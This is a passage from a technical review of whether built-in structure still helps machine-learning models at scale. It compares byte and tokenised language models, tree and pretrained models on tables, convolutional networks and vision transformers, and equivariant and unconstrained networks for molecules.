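| Left to right | 0.8 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.3 |
| Masked diffusion | 1.2 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 34.3 |
| Masked diffusion | 1.0 (projected) | 4.4 × 10^20 | 9.0 × 10^21 | 20.5 |

Lee and colleagues predict a crossover at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs for left-to-right models, well below the budget of a modern frontier run, and at 4.2 × 10^26 for masked diffusion models. They argue that a left-to-right model always has access to the preceding bytes, so it can predict the rest of a word from the first few letters, whereas random masking can hide some of those letters. The value of the tokeniser therefore depends on the order in which the model predicts. Both crossovers are extrapolations,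 and the one for diffusion is so far outside the data that it deserves little weight.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that tokenised models performed better than byte models at every compute budget they tested. At equal parameter counts, byte models performed better, because reading longer sequences gave them more computation per parameter. Giving the tokenised models extra computation by running their layers four times closed most of that gap. These results are consistent with those of Lee and colleagues if the crossover lies beyond the budgets Wang and colleagues tested.

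Byte models were clearly better at tasks that involve individual letters. On a word-manipulation benchmark, Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.9%, compared with 80.8% for its tokenised counterpart.

The byte models also developed something like a tokeniser. When one copied a string of words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the words. Wang and colleagues then averaged each local group of bytes into one vector in seven of the model's 28 layers, which made the sequence in those layers about four times shorter. Performance stayed close to the original without retraining, but the same change badly damaged the tokenised model.

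Other researchers build the grouping into the architecture. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) starts a new group, or patch, where the next byte is hard to predict. A large transformer processes the patches, and smaller layers convert between patches and bytes. In experiments with up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes, the design matched tokenised models at equal compute. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the design overtook tokenised models at around 10^22 FLOPs, but notes that people still chose the rule for placing patch boundaries.

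H-Net, which Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu introduced in 2025, learns where to split text together with the rest of the model. They reported that, with equal compute and data, a version with one level of grouping beat a transformer using BPE, and a version with more levels performed as well as a tokenised transformer twice its size.

Simpler patches give less impressive results. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared fixed-length patches with BPE at 350 million parameters. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, the BPE model was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the other tasks. One BPE model's score on code worsened from 0.600 bits per byte under matched conditions to 0.843 when the test passages were longer than those it had trained on, which misleadingly made the byte model look better.

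At frontier scale, tokenisers may no longer make training more efficient, at least for left-to-right models, yet developers have mostly kept them. A plain byte model needs about four steps to generate the text that a tokenised model generates in one, so it would be less efficient to run even if training were equally efficient. The designs that avoid these extra steps reintroduce some way of grouping bytes.

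### Why trees beat neural networks on tables

Tables were the main exception to the rise of deep learning. The standard method was gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests, such as whether a person's income is above $40,000. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. People often helped by adding columns, such as the ratio of debt to income, which a tree can only approximate with many separate tests of debt and income.

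Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared the two approaches on 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. They tried about 400 settings per dataset, and trees won however much tuning they allowed. They then altered the data to find out why:

- Smoothing the training targets hurt trees much more than neural networks, which suggests that real tables contain abrupt changes that the networks were already failing to learn.
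- Adding irrelevant columns hurt simple neural networks more than trees.
- Replacing the columns with random mixtures of all of them, a rotation in the mathematical sense, reversed the ranking and put neural networks ahead.

A simple fully connected network learns equally well whether its inputs are age and weight or two combinations of age and weight. Decision trees split on one column at a time, so they benefit when each column has its own meaning. The network's symmetry was wrong for tables, and at this scale it performed worse than trees, whose prior fit the data better.

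### TabPFN and synthetic tables

TabPFN, a neural network for tables, gets its prior mainly from artificial data. Hollmann and colleagues generated around 100 million datasets for each training run. To make one, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and picks some of the resulting quantities as columns and one as the target. The links between causes and effects include small neural networks and decision trees, so the data includes the abrupt rules that tree models handle well.

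A transformer then learns to predict hidden targets across all these datasets, and in effect learns a general procedure for learning from tables. Given the labelled rows of a real table and the rows to predict, it produces answers in a single pass without changing its parameters.

On datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program. Hollmann and colleagues scored classification on a scale from 0 for the worst method on each dataset to 1 for the best. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost averaged 0.752. After tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost averaged 0.822. This scale exaggerates small differences, so the scores are better evidence that TabPFN won often than that it won by a lot. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN also outperformed a combination of the strongest alternatives that had taken four hours to tune.

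*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) uses TabPFN as an example of a model whose inductive bias comes mainly from its training tasks rather than from a specialised architecture. That is mostly right, although the 2025 version also had attention along rows and columns, designed so that their order would not matter.

### The position in 2026

TabPFN's row limit rose from 1,000 in its first version to a million in the version that *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes. Competitors adopted the same approach. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists one, TabICLv2, which uses synthetic data from both causal models and trees.

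Large tables remained difficult for pretrained models. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets. At least one pretrained model matched or beat every conventional method on 70% of the datasets, but the pretrained models fell far behind on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows. They also did worse on grouped data, where the test rows might come from a hospital that is absent from the training rows. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so bias against pretrained models probably doesn't explain these results. The result for large tables is expected if an invented prior mostly makes up for a shortage of real data.

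Prior Labs narrowed the gap in September. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark, where its best version beat the strongest conventional method in 96% of comparisons. It also ranked first overall on a core subset of the *Beyond IID* tests, but tuned neural networks trained separately on each dataset still did better on large, grouped or time-ordered data. Boosted trees no longer led in any of those three categories.

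Feature engineering still helps, even with pretrained models. *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) automatically adds columns such as ratios, products and comparisons with a group's average. This improved the average performance of all four models tested, including an earlier TabPFN. The augmented models set new best results on 24 of TabArena's 51 datasets, or 19 when two newer pretrained models are included. The non-linear models gained even more on the benchmark's larger tables, which have 10,000 to 100,000 rows. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that more rows make it easier to tell useful new columns from accidental patterns. This is some evidence against the idea that hand-designed features matter only when data is scarce, though the comparison predates TabPFN-3.5.

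TabPFN-3.5 dropped several hand-made transformations that earlier versions applied to each table, but it added a new one to the network's input that ranks each value against the others in its column. Its synthetic data also includes more grouped tables and more columns with many categories, two of the cases in which earlier versions struggled.

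## Did image models still need convolution once data grew?

AlexNet learned its image features from data but kept convolution, and convolutional networks dominated computer vision for the rest of the 2010s. From 2020, transformers with far fewer built-in assumptions about images began to replace them. It is less clear whether dropping convolution made the transformers better, because later comparisons with stronger convolutional networks ended in near ties.

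### The two assumptions in convolution

Each detector in a convolutional layer covers only a small window of the image, which assumes that nearby pixels matter most to each other (locality). Using the same weights in every window assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

Both assumptions save parameters. Suppose a layer takes a 32 × 32 greyscale image and produces one number for each pixel. Ignoring the edges, it needs this many weights:

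| Layer | Weights per output | Total weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 × 3 windows, with different weights at each position | 9 | 9,216 |
| Convolution: 3 × 3 windows, with the same weights everywhere | 9 | 9 |

A real layer has many such detectors, but 64 of them would need only 576 weights, compared with 67 million for the fully connected version. Sharing weights also makes the layer equivariant to shifts. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, so does the layer's response to it.

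Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, write convolution and attention in a similar form, which makes the difference easy to see. If x_j is the input at position j and y_i is the output at position i, then

convolution: y_i = Σ w_(i−j) x_j, summed over positions j near i

attention: y_i = Σ A_(ij) x_j, summed over all positions j

The convolution weight w depends only on the offset between the two positions and is the same for every image. The attention weight A changes with the image's contents, and this flexibility makes overfitting easier when data is limited.

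### How a Vision Transformer works

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies an almost standard transformer to images. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Cut the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches.
2. Write each patch as a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours) and multiply the list by a learned matrix to get a vector. Every patch uses the same matrix.
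3. Add a learned vector for the patch's position. At the start of training, these vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours.
4. Pass the patch vectors through a transformer, along with one extra vector whose final value determines the image's category.

This design keeps part of both assumptions. The pixels in a patch enter the network together, which is a form of locality, and all patches go through the same weights. The patch step is itself a convolution with large windows that don't overlap. But after that step, any patch can use information from any other, and the model has to learn the layout of the image.

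The Vision Transformer learned much of the two-dimensional layout of image patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches developed similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. In the early layers, some of the attention concentrated on nearby patches, much as a convolution would. Position vectors designed by hand for two dimensions did not significantly improve performance.

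### The reversal between small and large datasets

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, by pretraining both on datasets of different sizes and testing them on other image tasks. The ResNets did better after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but the ViTs did better after pretraining on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of 303 million images.

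"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also reports results from training on random subsets of JFT-300M, which kept the type of image constant. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet of similar computational cost on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more.

When trained on the full dataset, ViTs matched the average performance of ResNets with about a quarter to half of the compute. The largest ViT reached 88.55% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, while a large ResNet reached 87.54% and took about four times as much chip time to train.

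Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tested hybrids, in which a ResNet processed the image before the transformer. The hybrids were slightly better than plain ViTs at small compute budgets, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. The result surprised the team, who had expected convolution to help with local detail at any size. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

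But a different hybrid kept its advantage at a larger scale. Dai and colleagues compared five designs of similar size, from all convolution to a ViT-style transformer. On ImageNet, designs with more convolution generally had a smaller gap between training and test performance. On JFT-300M, the best designs used convolution in the early stages and attention in the later ones. The ViT-style design came next, and the all-convolution design came last.

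Dai and colleagues then scaled up one of the mixed designs, CoAtNet, and pretrained it on 3 billion images. It reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.45% for the largest ViT at the time, using about two-thirds of the compute. A smaller CoAtNet matched the ViT's 90.45% with less than a quarter of the compute. The result may differ from that of the earlier hybrids because they put a standard ResNet in front of the transformer, whereas Dai and colleagues enlarged the convolutional part as the model grew. CoAtNet differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of convolution.

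### Modernising a convolutional network

The ResNet design dated from 2015, so comparing it with a ViT also meant comparing old design habits with new ones. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, measured how much this mattered. They started with a ResNet and copied design choices from transformers one at a time, without adding attention, to produce a network called ConvNeXt.

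| Stage of the redesign | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
| Modern training: 300 passes over the data (up from 90), a newer optimiser and more data augmentation | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, with a patch-style first layer | 79.5% |
| A separate filter for each channel, in a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks rearranged, with windows of 7 × 7 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation and normalisation steps, and other small changes | 82.0% |

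Nearly half of the improvement came from better training alone. The final network beat a Swin Transformer that used similar compute and scored 81.3%. Swin itself partly restores convolution's assumptions by restricting attention to local windows.

ConvNeXt also relaxed the assumption of locality. Enlarging its convolution windows from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raised accuracy from 79.9% to 80.6%, but even larger windows brought no further gain. So some locality was harmless, but the windows in older networks were too small.

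The results were similar with more data. After pretraining on 14 million images, a large ConvNeXt scored 87.5%, compared with 87.3% for the matching Swin, and the largest ConvNeXt reached 87.8%. Liu and colleagues also built versions with the same overall shape as a plain ViT. Trained on ImageNet alone, these came within 0.2 percentage points of the ViTs at all three sizes tested. But even the 14 million images used for pretraining were far fewer than the 300 million at which ViTs had shown their full advantage.

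### Convolution with billions of images

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) ran the larger test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They used NFNet, a purely convolutional design published at about the same time as the first ViTs, and pretrained it with its architecture unchanged on JFT-4B, a set of about 4 billion labelled images. The runs used between 400 and 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss followed a power law in compute, as it does for language models.

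They then compared its ImageNet accuracy with published ViT results, estimating how long each ViT would take to pretrain on the same chips:

| Model | Type | Pretraining, in TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

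Extra data augmentation during the final training on ImageNet raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. At this scale, convolution was neither a lasting advantage nor a handicap. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than convolutional networks for the same performance, but that saving disappeared against a stronger convolutional network, which suggests that much of it came from the choice of baseline.

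Smith and colleagues say that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson" because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible architectures. Their result supports Sutton's claim that the benefit of built-in knowledge levels off, but not his claim that such knowledge eventually holds progress back, since the convolutional network kept up.

The comparison has several limitations. The ViTs had trained on a different version of the dataset, with 3 billion images, and other teams had tuned them. The NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4 chips and ran less efficiently on other hardware. No NFNet used as much compute as ViT-G/14, and models that score near 90% on one benchmark may still differ on harder tasks. Both kinds of model also relied on labelled images, whereas many later vision models learn from captions or from images alone.

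### Removing locality

NFNets and ViTs both build in some locality and share weights across positions, so their tie can't show whether an image model needs either. *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran et al., 2024) removed locality completely by making every pixel its own token. The model starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours, but it still applies the same weights to every pixel.

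On CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32 × 32 images, the pixel model scored 86.4% and a ViT of the same size with 2 × 2 patches scored 83.7%. On low-resolution ImageNet pictures, the largest pixel model scored 76.9% and the matching patch model scored 75.6%. These results show that locality is unnecessary, but they don't show that removing it is efficient, since the pixel models had four times as many tokens and therefore used more compute.

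Weight sharing appears to matter more. Nguyen and colleagues took a standard ViT and swapped pixels in the same way in every image before cutting it into patches. When nearly all the pixels had moved, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position vectors instead lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. They argue that shuffling also undermines weight sharing. Once each patch contains pixels from unrelated places, a detector that is useful for one patch is no longer useful for the next.

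Treating each pixel as a token takes a lot of compute at normal resolution. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, 256 times the usual number of patches, so full attention would compare about 65,000 times as many pairs. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using a model without full attention, so its compute grew only in proportion to the number of tokens.

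| Patch size | Tokens per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 82.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 784 | 83.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 84.3% |
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 84.5% |
| 1 × 1 | 50,176 | 84.6% |

Wang and colleagues argue that patches are a compromise forced by limited compute and that researchers should reconsider them as compute grows. Smaller patches consistently improve results, but most of the gain comes from the first reduction in patch size. The last reduction quadruples the number of tokens for a gain of 0.1 points. Patches, like the tokenisers of language models, seem to last because they make the input much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

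### What vision models use in 2026

The Vision Transformer (ViT) is now the usual choice for large vision models. Meta's DINOv3 family, released in 2025, is built around a ViT with 7 billion parameters, which was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026). Meta then trained smaller networks to reproduce what that model had learned, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports that these include both ViTs and ConvNeXts. The ConvNeXts, which are convolutional, have 29 to 198 million parameters and are meant to run on users' own devices, so the family still uses convolution where computing power is limited.

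Multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, mostly use ViTs too. In the common design, described in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), a separately trained vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a small connecting layer passes them to a language model. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter scientific model, and the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) both describe ViT encoders that accept images at their original resolution.

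Convenience probably explains this choice better than accuracy does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept their design close to the original transformer partly so that they could reuse efficient software written for language models. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that ViTs are more accurate, but they mention the practical advantage of using similar components for several kinds of data. This is indirect evidence about developers' motives, and the comparisons that found similar accuracy tested image classification, which is only one of a multimodal model's tasks.

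In medical imaging, the better architecture depends on the task. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a convolutional network and a ViT on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans. The convolutional network was better at outlining organs and tumours and at detecting abnormalities, tasks that require precise locations. The ViT was better at classifying scans, retrieving similar ones and generating reports. The paper concludes that large-scale pretraining sharpened these differences instead of removing them. The training method may account for part of the ViT's lead, since an older convolutional model trained differently nearly matched the ViT's average classification score.

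*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) offers some evidence for a similar conclusion. ViTs with more classification training or higher-resolution inputs generally answered questions about images better, but they did not consistently locate objects better. Several things changed at once in those comparisons, so the results are only suggestive. They fit the idea that built-in spatial structure helps when the training task does little to encourage learning where things are.

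### Removing the vision encoder

Some developers now remove the separate vision encoder and feed image patches straight into the language model. An encoder's knowledge comes largely from its training data, but giving images their own processing stage is a structural choice.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without a visual encoder at 11 sizes, up to 44 billion parameters. The two designs performed almost identically on text. On data that combined images and text, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute at the largest budget, but they were improving faster. Based on the fitted curves, they would catch up at about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 1.2 × 10^22 if developers train on five times the usual amount of data for each model size. Both figures are far below the roughly 10^25 FLOPs of a recent flagship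 model, but they are extrapolations that assume the encoder stays the same size while the language model grows. Catching up is predicted to take much more compute for captions and for reading text in images than for science and mathematics problems.

Other comparisons disagree about whether the encoder helps. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch and found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder. Models without one were stronger at small sizes. Chen and colleagues pretrained their encoder, which could explain the difference. But *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports an advantage for an encoder that was also trained from scratch. The model with the encoder averaged 44.4% on visual questions, compared with 39.0% for the model without it, and the gap was especially large for questions about documents.

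Google has already released an encoder-free model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which takes raw image patches and raw sound. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes improved vision encoders for the rest of the family. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says the model drops separate encoders because they add delay and use more memory. It does not claim that removing them improves accuracy.

Encoder-free models can still have structure designed for images. A language model normally lets each token attend only to earlier ones, but Chen and colleagues let all the patches of an image attend to each other. On image-and-text data, this saved only about 1% of the compute on average, but the saving grew with the compute budget.

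## Does building in rotational symmetry still pay at large scale?

Rotational symmetry is a stronger test of built-in structure than convolution. An image detector may need to treat the top of a photograph differently from the bottom, but the forces inside a molecule do not depend on which way the molecule faces. The assumption of symmetry is therefore correct for molecules, and the only question is whether building it in is worthwhile. Several developers of large protein models have decided it is not, while many of the most accurate models of atomic forces still include it.

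### What the symmetry requires

A network f is equivariant to a set of transformations if, for every input x and every transformation g in the set,

f(g x) = g f(x)

Suppose a rotationally equivariant network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule. If it predicts a force of (2, 0, 0) on one atom, then after a quarter turn of the molecule about the vertical axis, it must predict (0, 2, 0) on the same atom. The molecule's energy is a single number that must not change, a special case of equivariance called invariance.

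Developers can build in the symmetry by restricting what each layer can compute. The simplest designs use only distances and angles, which stay the same when a molecule rotates. Others add vectors that rotate with the molecule, or higher-order features that describe finer directional detail. A feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, so order 0 is a single number, order 1 is a vector with three components, and order 4 has nine. The layers can combine these features only in ways that preserve the symmetry, and the amount of computation this takes grows quickly with the order.

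The alternatives to built-in symmetry do not restrict the network's architecture. Data augmentation randomly rotates each molecule and its correct forces together, while a symmetry penalty adds the network's errors on rotated copies of each example to the loss. Both methods produce only approximate symmetry. Users can reduce the remaining error by averaging predictions over many orientations, but each prediction then requires more computation.

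### Protein models

AlphaFold 2, the program with which Google DeepMind won a protein-structure prediction contest in 2020, had rotational geometry built into its final stage. Its main part, the trunk, compared a protein with related sequences and computed a vector for every pair of amino acids. The final stage then gave each amino acid a position and an orientation in space, and refined them with an operation called invariant point attention:

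1. For each amino acid, the network computes a few points relative to that amino acid's own position and orientation.
2. It places all these points in one shared space and measures the distances between them.
3. It gives two amino acids more weight on each other if their points lie close together.

Turning the whole protein leaves these distances unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same too.

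DeepMind dropped this stage in AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues described in 2024. The replacement is a diffusion network, which starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. The network works on raw coordinates without equivariant operations, and learns the symmetry from randomly rotated training structures. The team said it made the change because simplifying the final stage of AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only slightly, and because describing everything by the orientations of amino acids was awkward for DNA, drugs and other molecules that the new version had to handle.

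AlphaFold 3 kept much of its other built-in structure. The trunk still has a vector for every pair of tokens. It updates the vector for tokens A and C using the vectors for A and B and for B and C, because the three distances have to form a triangle. The model also still uses related sequences. Because the trunk works mainly with relations between tokens, much of the network has little to learn about rotations.

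Later models removed more of the built-in structure. In 2025, Nvidia researchers introduced Proteina, which generates new protein backbones with a non-equivariant transformer and makes the triangle updates optional. The same year, Apple researchers introduced SimpleFold, which predicts structures without pair vectors or triangle updates. They report that the model, which has up to 3 billion parameters, is competitive with leading folding models.

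SimpleFold still depends indirectly on the older designs, because most of the about 9 million structures in its training data were predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. In that sense, the data supplies the prior in two ways, through random rotations and through examples produced by a geometry-aware model. None of these projects is a controlled test of symmetry, since each also changed the task, the training data and the rest of the network.

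### A controlled test with colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues designed a cleaner comparison. They simulated solid objects falling and colliding, and trained networks to predict where each object would be a moment later. A simulator can produce as much data as needed, and the symmetry is exact as long as the direction of gravity rotates with the scene. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant transformer that has a similar layout but also uses 16-number features, which can represent points, directions and rotations.

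The equivariant network had roughly half the error of the ordinary one at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. With C as the number of operations, the fitted curves were

ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the symmetry seems to have improved the constant without changing the exponent. According to these curves, the ordinary transformer would need about 21 times as much compute to match the equivariant one at 10^16 operations, and about 9 times as much at 10^19. The fall from 21 to 9 comes from the small difference in exponents, so it may not be real.

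Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the compute at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens. The equivariant network's lead grew as data became scarce. Augmentation eliminated this lead when the non-equivariant network trained on the same examples thousands of times, but made no difference when it saw each example only once. In this experiment, augmentation made up for the equivariant network's advantage in data efficiency, but not its advantage in compute efficiency.

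Apart from rotational symmetry, both networks had a lot of built-in structure. Each restricted half of its attention to parts of the same object, and each moved every object as a rigid whole, which had improved performance substantially in early tests. The ordinary transformer was therefore "unconstrained" only with respect to rotations and related movements.

### Force fields and the scaling exponent

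Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the better exponents for symmetric networks, mentioned earlier, by training networks on quantum-mechanical calculations of energies and forces for 34 million molecules. All were message-passing networks, which repeatedly update the description of each atom using information from its neighbours. One was unconstrained, and the other three built in rotational symmetry in different ways.

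They fitted each network's error as F × C^(−γ), where C is compute in PFLOPs (10^15 operations). The last two columns are calculated from their fitted values of F and γ.

| Network | What it carries | F | Exponent γ | Error at 1 PFLOP | Error at 1,000 PFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | raw positions, no constraint | 0.928 | 0.142 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| MC-EGNN | arrows (order 1) | 0.775 | 0.173 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
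| GemNet-OC | distances and angles (order 0) | 0.488 | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.084 |
| eSEN | high-order features (order 2 and above) | 0.703 | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.043 |

The unconstrained network's error is 1.3 times eSEN's at 1 PFLOP and 8 times eSEN's at 1,000 PFLOPs. GemNet-OC, which is symmetric like eSEN, has lower error than eSEN below about 12 PFLOPs and higher error above that.

eSEN also had larger exponents for data and model size. As the number of training atoms grew, the part of the error due to limited data fell with an exponent of 0.31 for the unconstrained network and 0.75 for eSEN. The corresponding exponents for model size were 0.28 and 0.82. But for the colliding objects, Brehmer and colleagues found a better model-size exponent for the ordinary transformer.

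Augmentation did not close the gap for molecules. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained for 100 passes over 1% of the data, the unconstrained network began to overfit and its power law broke down. Random rotations acted like fresh data and restored the original exponent of about 0.14. But eSEN kept its better exponent under the same conditions, so its lead continued to grow.

The symmetry penalty required five rotated copies of every example, so each training step took six times as much compute. With the scaling exponent unchanged, that implies about 29% more error than training without the penalty at equal compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only one form of penalty, and one that needs less compute might do better.

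### What these comparisons measure

Operation counts can make equivariant networks look more efficient than they are. Brehmer and colleagues report that two of their models with the same nominal count could differ by as much as tenfold in real training time. The equivariant transformer performs many small operations that leave a graphics chip partly idle. A tenfold slowdown would cancel the ninefold saving at their largest budget, although the slowdown was most noticeable for small models and better software could reduce it.

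This objection is weaker for the study of molecules, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware. When they plotted error against GPU-hours, the symmetric networks still improved faster.

The unconstrained baseline is a bigger problem. The study used a plain message-passing network instead of an ordinary transformer, because transformer training became unstable as the models grew. The message-passing network got worse with more layers, a known weakness of the design, while the equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. Its low scaling exponent may partly reflect this weakness. In vision, much of the transformer's apparent advantage over convolution disappeared once researchers compared it with a stronger convolutional network. A stronger unconstrained baseline could similarly shrink the equivariant networks' advantage here.

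The networks also differ in more than symmetry. All three constrained networks have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Going from the unconstrained network to the simplest equivariant one changes the exponent by only 0.03. GemNet-OC has no directional features, but its exponent is clearly better than that of MC-EGNN, which has them. One likely reason is that GemNet-OC's messages depend on the arrangement of four atoms at a time instead of two. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the highest order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4, its exponent improved, although both versions were equally symmetric.

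Most of the difference in exponents seems to come from how much geometric detail a network can represent. Simple theory supports this. The molecules have about 27 atoms on average, so a structure has about 81 coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes only three of them. If symmetry helped only by lowering the dimension of the problem, the exponent would hardly change. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that this doesn't match the observed difference and suggest that symmetry does more than reduce dimension, but it is also possible that symmetry is not the main cause.

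But high-order features are useful partly because equivariant layers track how they rotate, so the benefits of detail and symmetry may be hard to separate. The simplest equivariant network may also have too little capacity to benefit fully from its symmetry. Still, the exponents in the table measure whole architectures, so it would be wrong to read 0.142 as the exponent without symmetry and 0.403 as the exponent with it.

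### A plain transformer for molecules

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) scaled an ordinary transformer. They took the architecture of the language model Llama 2, removed its position markers, and gave it the type and coordinates of each atom. The network had no list of neighbouring atoms and no built-in rotational symmetry, though they trained it on randomly rotated molecules. They compared a 1-billion-parameter version with a small eSEN trained on the same 4 million molecules with about the same compute.

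| | eSEN | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | about 10^20 | 8.5 × 10^19 |
| Energy error (meV) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time to process 100 atoms | 26.3 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Atoms processed per second in training | over 32,000 | over 42,000 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. Forces matter more for simulating how molecules move, so the transformer was not clearly better. But it was faster to train and run, despite having over 160 times as many parameters, because current chips and software suit its operations.

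The result is hard to reconcile with the scaling curves for message passing. If the fits of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh still held at 10^20 operations, an unconstrained network would have about 27 times eSEN's error. The two studies use different error measures and training schedules, so this is only a rough comparison, but the difference between 27 and 1.4 is large. The plain message-passing network may have been an unusually poor baseline, a 6-million-parameter eSEN may be too small to make good use of that much compute, or both may be true.

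The transformer learned some of the structure that designers normally build in. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of the distance and became weak at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where other models usually cut off interactions. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, which for a single force vector means an error of less than about 8 degrees.

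To scale the transformer, Kreiman and colleagues needed large batches and sometimes had to restart an unstable run with a lower learning rate. This supports Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's report that ordinary transformers are unstable on this task, but it also shows that the instability can be overcome.

### Unconstrained models on benchmarks

The Point-Edge Transformer (PET) is a compromise between a plain transformer and a fully symmetric network. It models interactions only between nearby atoms, and its output doesn't depend on the order in which the atoms are listed. Because it uses relative positions, shifting the whole structure doesn't change the output either. The only symmetries it has to learn from augmented data are rotations and reflections. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* that rotations are much easier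 to learn than translations or reorderings of the atoms, since about 20,000 rotated copies would cover them for a typical group of neighbouring atoms.

The largest PET model, with 730 million parameters, scored 0.924 on the main accuracy measure of Matbench Discovery, a benchmark of how well models identify stable crystals. eSEN, an equivariant model, scored 0.925. PET had the lowest error in predicting heat conduction, at 0.119, compared with 0.125 for NequIP, which is also equivariant, and 0.170 for eSEN. PET's predictions were averaged over a set of orientations, but the averaging substantially changed only the predicted shapes of crystals.

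On SPICE, a collection of small molecules and protein fragments, the ranking of eSEN, which is equivariant, and PET, which is not, changed with model size. The small eSEN had lower force errors than the small PET on six of the seven parts of the test set, but the large PET had lower force errors than the large eSEN on five of the seven and lower energy errors on all seven. If equivariance helped more as models grew, eSEN's lead should have widened.

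This reversal is suggestive, but the training was not matched. The larger PET has 190 million parameters and the smaller one 14 million, and both PET models trained for three times as many passes over the data as eSEN's developers had reported. Bigi and colleagues had no training times for eSEN, so they infer from the speed of the finished models that the large versions took about the same compute to train.

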